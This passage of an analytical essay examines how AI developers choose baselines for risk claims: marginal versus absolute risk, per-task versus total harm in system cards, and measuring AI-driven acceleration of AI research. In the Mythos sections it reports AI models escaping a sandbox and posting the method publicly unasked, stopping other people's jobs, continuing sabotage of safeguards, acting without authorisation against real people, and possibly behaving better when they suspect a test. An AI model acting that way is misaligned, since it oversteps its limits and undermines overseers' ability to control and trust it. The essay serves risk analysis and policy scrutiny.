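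Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it. Anthropic itself decides whether the role was major. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this extra approval as required whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but the July version of the policy requires it only when marginal risk plays a major role.

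Anthropic's policy defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks from a rival's model on its own, but the rival could prevent them, and so could a government with the power to regulate both companies.

An appendix to the policy also uses competitors as a reason to be stricter about models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. This second commitment doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless or secretive.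 Both commitments require more evidence than the marginal risk argument, since the policy sets no standard of proof for claiming that rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances.

### Absolute and marginal risk in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (roughly, models that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), says that Anthropic also rates the risk from automated AI research as low and the risk from biological weapons as low but not negligible.

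The policy requires a rating of this kind for each danger. The rating has to describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so it can't be low just because rivals are worse. According to the review, the report also covers marginal risk, and a later part discusses Anthropic's effect on other developers and the benefits of its being a leading company. Anthropic concludes there that its continued work passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi sees some merit in the argument but doubts that a company can be objective about this question.

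The report describes several ways in which Anthropic speeds up its competitors, which matters for the choice of baseline. Some competitors train their models on Claude's answers, and others use Claude in their development work. Anthropic's research spreads, and its commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. So competitors' models would probably be weaker if Anthropic didn't exist.

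In the opening section's invented example, a new release raised the yearly chance of a serious misuse event from 4% to 4.2%. If the company had also helped its rivals in these ways, and without that help their models would have brought the chance to only 3.5%, the company would have added 0.7 percentage points in total. A comparison that takes the rivals' models as given would include only 0.2 of those points.

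### Three things a company would have to know

Before relaxing a safeguard, a company would have to establish that a rival's model had passed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explains how the company would do this.

Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic, for example, added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether it had crossed one. Judging a rival's closed model is harder, because a company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate the model's abilities. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist yet. Joint testing would help, and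 some companies have already worked together on evaluations.

When a company compares its safeguards with a rival's, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. Companies keep some protections secret, and an outsider can't detect all of them by using the model. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods.

A company may not know how well its own safeguards are working. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on some contractors' conversations. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web. It covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to the review by thezvi. Since Anthropic took eleven months to fix this, a competitor would have had little chance of judging its safeguards correctly from outside.

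A company that knew everything about its rival would still have to decide how much extra risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework rules out a "meaningful" increase, and Anthropic's earlier policy referred to a "small" one, but neither gave a number.

If a company were right nine times in ten about each of the three judgments, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right about all three only 73% of the time. In practice, its mistakes are probably biased. Williams and colleagues expect companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and a company that would save money by judging its rival dangerous has a further incentive to do so.

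### When matching a rival leaves total risk unchanged

Suppose the company correctly judges that the rival's model is equally capable and less well protected. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the company could match the rival without adding to the total risk.

| Condition | What has to be true | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the rival's model | Questionable |
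| Low switching costs | Attackers can start using it with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Attackers gain nothing by using both models together | Unlikely |

The risk added by dropping safeguards depends partly on how many people already know about the rival's model. Suppose 100 people a year look for help with an attack. Sixty already use the rival's model, which is equally capable and unprotected. The other 40 know only the company's better-known chatbot, which refuses to help. If the company drops its safeguards to the rival's level, all 100 get help, two thirds more than before.

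Switching from a chatbot on a website to an open-weight model can also be harder than it looks, because it may require powerful hardware and some skill to set up. These obstacles stop few professionals but may well stop an angry teenager.

The last condition fails when two models are good at different things. A hacker could use one to find a flaw in a company's software and the other to write the email that tricks an employee into opening an attachment. If both models help freely, the hacker can do more than with either alone. Only nearly identical models would avoid this problem, and models from different companies are rarely that similar.

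Accidents are different, because the people harmed aren't looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 10 million users and gives dangerously bad medical advice to one in a million of them each year, or 10 people. A company with 100 million users then removes the safeguards that had prevented such cases, and its chatbot starts giving dangerous advice at the same rate. The company could truthfully say that its chatbot was no worse than the rival's, but the total number of cases would have risen from 10 a year to 110.

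The argument for matching a rival is therefore strongest for misuse by skilled attackers who can already download an equally capable, well-known model. It hardly applies to ordinary users, whose risk depends on the product they use.

### Forty acceptable releases

Small increases in risk can accumulate even when every company judges its own releases correctly. Suppose eight companies each release five models a year, and each release adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which the companies consider acceptable. The 40 releases would add 10 points in a year. If the companies had underestimated the increase from each release by 0.1 points, the total would be 14 points.

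The distinction between pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains why this might go unnoticed. A post-AI baseline rises with every release, while a pre-AI baseline stays fixed. If a company in this example instead measured from a fixed date at the start of the year, it would get the figures in the last column.

| Release | Added to the models already available | Added since the start of the year |
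|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.25 points | 0.25 points |
| 10th | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |
| 20th | 0.25 points | 5 points |
| 40th | 0.25 points | 10 points |

The fixed baseline shows the total rise in risk but is unfair to the last company, which would seem to have added 10 points when it added a quarter of a point. The moving baseline measures that company's contribution correctly but doesn't show the total. Publishing both figures would give a much clearer picture than publishing only one. The paper recommends that developers at least state which baseline they use, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable.

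A limit on each release is also easy to get around. A company whose next model would add a full point could release it as four upgrades of 0.25 points each, all of which would pass. A yearly limit for each company would stop this, but eight companies with a limit of 1.25 points each could still add 10 points in total. Only a limit on the combined increase would prevent that, and someone would have to track how much each company adds.

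The 10-point total assumes that each release brings a new danger, so it isn't a forecast. If the later models only repeated what the earlier ones could do, most of them would add much less than 0.25 points. Better defences could also bring the total down during the year. But a company that looks only at its own release can't tell whether the total is rising by 10 points or hardly at all.

Standards could also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which one developer abandons a safeguard and the others follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would slow this down, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards almost to the least careful developer's level, but not below it. That developer would still determine how far the others could lower their standards.

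### Two developers or three

The marginal risk argument gives its most striking results when the danger is already enormous. In the opening section's example, each company had an 80% chance of building a deadly AI and a 10% chance of having made it safe. If the companies' chances are independent, then with n companies

chance of catastrophe = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

The first bracket is the chance that at least one company succeeds, and 0.9 is the chance that the first such AI, which decides the outcome, is unsafe.

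| Companies | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The marginal figure is about 3 points, a tenth of the roughly 30 points that each of the three companies would be responsible for if they shared the risk equally. It correctly measures only how much safer the world would be if one company stopped and the other two carried on exactly as before. A company that considers only its own choice has good reason to want to know this.

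But all three companies can give the same answer. Each adds 2.88 percentage points, for a total of 8.64, while the chance of catastrophe is 89.28%, so more than 80 points of the risk don't appear in any company's account. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the fatal disease. Each owner could say that the worker would have died anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

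The 2.88-percentage-point increase in risk is also more serious than it looks. Adding the third company cuts the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 13.6% to 10.72%, a drop of more than a fifth. In any other industry, an increase of that size in the chance of killing everyone would be unacceptable.

The calculation leaves out coordination. If two of the three companies agreed to stop, the risk would fall from 89.28% to 72%, or by 17.28 points. That is three times the sum of the reductions from each stopping alone, because each company's withdrawal reduces the risk more when another withdraws too. If all three stopped, the risk would fall to zero.

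It also leaves out racing. Suppose a third company's arrival makes everyone hurry, and the chance of making the AI safe falls from 10% to 5%. The chance of catastrophe then becomes 94.24%, so the third company has added 7.84 percentage points, nearly three times as much as it did without racing.

Correlation between the companies' risks reduces how much risk each additional company adds. The companies use similar technology, so they may all succeed or all fail. If their chances of building the AI were perfectly correlated, the chance of catastrophe would be 72% with one company or with ten, so the third company would add no risk.

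The argument is much weaker when the danger is smaller. Suppose each company independently has a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system with disastrous results. The total risk is 1% with one company, 1.99% with two, and about 2.97% with three. The third company adds almost its full 1%, so the carelessness of the other two hardly excuses it. The true figure could be higher, since Williams and colleagues warn that several escaped systems might exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse. A company can therefore claim that its contribution is negligible only if it believes that the others have already made catastrophe very likely, or that all of them will succeed or fail together.

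### Transport safety and the European code

Transport regulators in Europe also compare new systems with existing ones. They use a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If three railway signalling systems in use caused one, two and six accidents per billion kilometres, a new system would have to match the safest of them. A clause like OpenAI's would permit the operator of the safest system to let its accident rate rise most of the way to six.

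A new signalling system also usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls, whereas a new AI model mostly adds to those already available. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut back on safety because a competitor had killed more passengers. The closest parallel they find is in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may count as a small addition to the risk. But those laboratories, unlike most AI developers, work under strict government oversight.

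In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable and then reduces the risk to that level. A clause about competitors lets the acceptable level change later in response to what another company does.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough about their safeguards for others to check them. This information would make it much easier to judge whether a rival's protections were weaker. But if the standard were updated to match industry practice, it could still decline as developers weakened their safeguards.

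Williams and colleagues find the EU's AI Act ambiguous about whether companies may use rivals' models as a baseline. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate commitments on security, which includes protecting a model from theft, and on safety. Williams and colleagues read the security commitment as allowing a comparison with open models, but find it less clear whether the safety commitment does. It makes sense to treat the two differently, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, while a safety filter also protects people who would never look for a more dangerous model. Those people lose that protection when the company removes the filter, whatever its rivals have released.

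## Claims that a new model is safer than the last one

Developers also compare a new model with their own previous one, especially in system cards. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports that the model did better than Opus 4.7 on most alignment measures. It took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions, and was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. A company can test both of its own models thoroughly, so this comparison avoids most of the guesswork of comparing against a rival's model.

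The company runs the new model and the last one on a fixed set of tests and reports how often each misbehaves. These rates don't account for how many people will use the new model, how much access they will give it, or how much damage it could do with that access. All of these tend to grow as models become more capable.

### Fewer bad actions per task, more in total

The harm that a model does in ordinary use is roughly

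harm = number of tasks × bad actions per task × average damage per bad action

A system card usually reports something close to the middle term. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a model that misbehaves half as often as the old one. Customers like it, so they give it ten times as much work. They also trust it with more important files and accounts, so each bad action does more harm.

| | Old model | New model | Change |
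|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 10 million | × 10 |
| Bad actions per 100,000 tasks | 2 | 1 | halved |
| Bad actions a month | 20 | 100 | × 5 |
| Average damage per bad action | $500 | $2,000 | × 4 |
| Total damage a month | $10,000 | $200,000 | × 20 |

The company can truthfully announce that its new model takes bad actions at half the old rate, although the number of bad actions has risen fivefold and the total damage 20-fold. To keep the damage at $10,000 a month, the company would have had to cut the rate by a factor of 40. If each of three releases halved the rate and multiplied use by ten, the company would report an improvement in all three system cards while the number of bad actions rose 125-fold.

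### Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". It also said that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

The evidence for the first claim is a comparison with earlier models. Behaviours related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, and so did the success rate of testers who tried to get the model to help with misuse. *Overview*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives a destructive action rate of 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. If the rate in ordinary use had fallen as much, people would have to give the new model about 31 times as much work before it took more destructive actions in total than the older one.

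Anthropic explains the second claim by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places, so the clients may be in more danger overall. Similarly, a more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or acts on bad intentions. Its methods are often hard for an ordinary user to follow, and because it usually works well, people are tempted to leave it unsupervised for longer.

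Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, splits the risk into two parts. To cause harm, a model has to attempt a harmful action, and the attempt has to succeed:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

If a new model attempts something harmful in one task per million instead of two, but succeeds 20% of the time instead of 5%, the chance of harm per task doubles. Mythos Preview appeared to pose less risk than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's own inclinations, but Anthropic attributed its higher overall risk to its greater abilities and the new uses they made possible.

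The number of customers mattered less here than in the invented example because Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. But Anthropic's own staff let it work more autonomously than any earlier model, often with more access and less supervision.

Some incidents during internal testing and use fit this explanation. A simulated user told an earlier version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked an earlier version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. These versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6.

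Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. Nearly all involved earlier versions, and Anthropic had not seen the final version misbehave as severely. There is therefore good evidence that a better-behaved model can do more damage, but the claim that the final version posed the greatest risk so far also depends on a judgment about what it might do.

### What the tests left out

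Anthropic didn't know how risky the earlier versions were when it first gave them to its staff. The worst behaviour occurred during long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in Anthropic's automated tests. Tests like these can compare two models fairly and still miss the situations where both are most dangerous.

The new model also did worse on a few tests. Outside evaluators gave it conversations in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. In a competitive exercise where the only instruction was to pursue a given goal, earlier versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6. A mix with more tests like these would have made the improvement look smaller.

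A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs that the model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main behavioural tests. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test more or less often.

Suppose a new model behaves perfectly when it suspects a test and otherwise behaves exactly like its predecessor, which never suspected a test. If the new model's suspicions were spread randomly across tests, its measured rate of misbehavior would be 29% lower, which is too little to explain a fall of more than half. But the suspicions are probably not random, because the scenarios that elicit misbehavior are often the most contrived, and a model may be most suspicious in those.

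The same question came up after AISI tested the later model Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. More generally, Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment benchmarks.

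Even a count of real incidents gives very different rates depending on what it is divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so the rate was one incident per 120 million transcripts. In its first search, the company had found three of the four among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or one per 47,000. This rate is more than 2,500 times as high, and it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to give a model internet access during such a test, because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of a connection.

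### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, without reference to the previous model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of these ratings in October 2025. The February *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) came next, followed by the April update on Mythos Preview. The August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

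| Date | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In April the rating was still "very low", and readers would not have known that the risk had risen if Anthropic had not added a comparison with earlier models. A comparison can reveal a change too small to move a model into the next category. The categories give some idea of the total risk, though not a numerical estimate.

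According to thezvi, Anthropic chose the "low" rating in August because it had become less certain, not because it had found its newest models to be worse behaved. The report's individual claims still pointed to a very low risk. One source of uncertainty was already visible in April. Anthropic had partly relied on the argument that earlier models had shown no dangerous hidden goals, so a similar new model probably had none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases.

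The ratings also differ in what they cover. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations, but the April and August assessments left these out. A narrower definition should lower the estimated risk, so this change can't explain why the rating went up.

In the February report, Anthropic uses "absolute" risk to mean the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. This is a reasonable way to judge whether Anthropic's practices would be good enough for everyone, but it doesn't measure the total risk from the models that companies actually have. If Anthropic's rivals were much more careless, that total could be high even though Anthropic's "absolute" rating was low.

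### Low risk because of limited ability

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They didn't think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

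The reason matters because it affects how long the rating will last. If models are safe mainly because they behave well, a more capable model that behaves equally well may also be safe. But if they are safe because they couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried, each increase in ability removes some of that protection, even when the new model gets better test scores than its predecessor. Similarly, a post from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, says that models at the level of Mythos Preview seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, so that model's alignment assessment wasn't critical. METR also accepted in November that the risk from automated research was low, although its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

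### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also hold a model to a fixed standard when deciding whether to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

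A month before the September decision about Astra's behavior, OpenAI had applied a standard based on the model's capabilities. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of Astra's development after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

Under a fixed standard, a model can improve on a poor predecessor and still fail, or do slightly worse than an excellent one and still pass. But a company can change its standard. thezvi expects leading developers to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold that it technically hadn't. That flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes the standard less useful to outsiders trying to predict what a company will do.

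### When the previous model is the right baseline

The previous model is the right baseline when a company is deciding whether to replace one deployed model with another. If the same customers will use the new model for the same tasks, with the same permissions, the number of tasks cancels out of the comparison. In the invented example, if the company had kept the old model and it had done all 10 million tasks, it would have taken 200 bad actions a month. The new model takes 100, so the replacement prevents half of them.

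But if nobody would have attempted the additional 9 million tasks without the new model, bad actions rise from 20 to 100. If people would have done those tasks by hand, making one comparable mistake per 100,000 tasks, there would have been 110 bad actions or mistakes in total, so the new model makes little difference.

Even when a new model simply replaces the old one, the damage can increase if customers give the new model more access. For example, 200 bad actions by the old model at $500 each would cost $100,000, while 100 by the new model at $2,000 each would cost $200,000. To benefit from the lower rate of bad actions, a company could keep the old permissions at first and extend them only after seeing how the new model behaves in real use.

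The previous model is also a good baseline for testing whether a new training method works, if little else has changed, but not for deciding whether to give a model to millions of new users or let it run unsupervised on a company's servers for the first time. For those decisions, the company needs an estimate of total harm under the planned use, including harm from older models that stay in service. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes regular risk assessments of a whole company as much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. A regular assessment can also cover the tasks and permissions that customers add in the months after the system card comes out.

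## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR agreed with Anthropic's low rating in August mainly because the models' abilities were limited. How long that reason holds depends on how fast those abilities grow, and AI now does much of the work of improving them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this could lead to what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic thinks this isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

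Faster AI research is a worry partly because it could leave too little time to build safeguards. A safeguard that takes a year to build will be ready for a danger two years away, but not if faster research brings that danger forward to six months from now. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that people may become less able to understand and control AI systems. It also notes that some observers see AI's role in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

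### Double the rate of progress

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, has a capability threshold for automated research that Anthropic can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could accelerate dramatically, meaning to double the rate that Anthropic would expect and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. On the most natural reading, both baselines are rates of progress without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

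In a footnote's example, a company triples its computing power in a year and better methods triple what it can do with each unit of computing, so the combined gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* describes the most acute danger as a much larger gain, between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in a year, and treats the doubling as a possible early warning.

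Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the rate of progress. In the footnote's example, if computing power still triples, better methods have to supply a 27-fold gain to reach the 81-fold total, and a 27-fold gain is three ordinary years of improvement in methods. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of their speed, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast.

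On the same assumptions, making researchers four times as fast would double the pace of improvement in methods. The overall yearly gain would rise from 9-fold to 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. A company could therefore report truthfully both that AI had made its researchers four times as fast and that progress had not doubled.

### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

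Progress might also slow for reasons unrelated to AI, while AI offsets the slowdown. Under the July revision, according to the policy's changelog, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it estimates that progress is dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools.

For example, suppose that before AI contributed much, progress was a ninefold gain each year, and call that pace 1.0. Also suppose that good ideas have since become harder to find, so the pace would now be 0.4 without AI but is still 1.0 with it.

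| | Pace | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI contributed much | 1.0 | 9-fold |
| Now, without AI | 0.4 | 2.4-fold |
| Now, with AI | 1.0 | 9-fold |

In this example, the current pace of progress is 1.0, the same as the historical trend, so research has not accelerated by that measure. But it is 2.5 times as fast as the 0.4 expected without AI. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling on both comparisons, so the pace would have to reach 2.0, twice the higher baseline. That is five times what people could manage without AI.

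The required pace also rises if progress would have sped up without AI. If a company bought enough computing power to expect a pace of 1.5 times the historical rate without any help from AI, it would have to reach 3.0, double the expected pace, rather than 2.0. This keeps Anthropic from attributing the effects of a spending boom to automation.

Anthropic made the July change because it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If AI's help has only been offsetting a slowdown, there may be a strong argument that it will keep doing so and the pace will stay the same. People who build safeguards also have to keep up with the actual pace, so if that is still 1.0, they have as much time as before.

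But the slowdown may not last. If a shortage of chips for experiments caused it, the pace without AI could return to 1.0 when the shortage ended. If AI still multiplied that pace by 2.5, the actual pace would jump to 2.5, well past the threshold. Until then, a company that watched only the trend would have seen a flat line even as AI's contribution grew. Cotra's argument makes this hidden growth more likely, because if each discovery is harder than the last, keeping progress steady takes more and more help from AI.

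A company can also come to depend heavily on its models while the trend stays flat. In the example, 0.6 of the 1.0 would disappear without AI, so the company would find it very hard to stop using a model it had begun to distrust. The policy covers some of this danger separately, under misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but the threshold for automated research would not detect it.

The trend is a sensible baseline for an alarm about runaway progress, as long as people don't assume that AI is contributing little just because the alarm hasn't gone off. A comparison with research without AI would give an earlier warning. Anthropic's policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards, and a doubling of progress relative to research without AI would suit one of those. This comparison is harder to make because a company can measure its actual progress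 (the 1.0) but has to estimate what its progress would have been without AI (the 0.4).

The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the August *Risk Report*'s coverage of Anthropic's models. thezvi finds the new wording fine, if harder to parse, but he thinks companies are too ready to change such rules when a model may be close to a threshold.

### Surveys, trends and tests that no longer help

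In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low and judged Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to automate the work fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because many of the tests for this ability had become too easy for the models.

In its original review, in May, METR agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and with 16 people, each answer shifts the result by about six percentage points. METR also objected, more broadly, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR said it would probably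 have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of information that emerged after the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

By August Anthropic was estimating acceleration as well as full automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The baseline there is the no-AI counterfactual. In the same report, in a passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic summarizes its threshold as doubling the pace "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which uses the trend as the baseline instead.

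The evidence for the August estimate was mixed. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's Opus models were on the old trend line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic didn't believe AI had caused the Mythos jump. thezvi found it hard to reconcile such a steady trend with everything else he saw, and doubted that growing difficulty could be holding progress back that much.

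Another test, CoBench, measures whether a model can find the underlying cause of past problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, but Anthropic had left out the problems that this model solved reliably, so the comparison is unfair to it. Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview would probably have been smaller with those problems included.

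Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Surveys have not made up for the tests' limits. Anthropic surveyed only 18 people for the April system card on Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's notes on the card (*Section 2*).

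Simple counts of output exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

The public version of the August report also sounded more certain than the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two"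 would have been more informative than "less than two".

### Which years count as normal

Using the historical trend as the baseline avoids guesses about a world without AI, but someone still has to choose the years that define the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much this choice matters for the jump to Mythos Preview. If the old trend ends at Opus 4.6, growth on the index rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3. Other break points, applied to the same models and scores, give factors as low as 1.86.

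In the autumn of 2026, METR made the most thorough attempt so far to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. Outsiders can check only part of the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

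METR concluded that Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for the capabilities index.

| How METR measured the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
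| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the bottom row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise in scores look faster than the real improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, so the index would understate its progress.

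Researchers also used AI during the baseline period. Code output per engineer at Anthropic began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it. If AI had already sped up research in the last months of the baseline period, METR's baseline is faster than the earlier pace without AI, and comparing against it understates the true acceleration.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. If the pace has risen from 1.0 to 2.0, METR's guess implies that it would be roughly 1.2 without AI. Progress would then be double the historical rate but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI. The no-AI baseline therefore makes AI's effect look smaller than the historical trend does, whereas in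 the invented slowdown it made the effect look larger.

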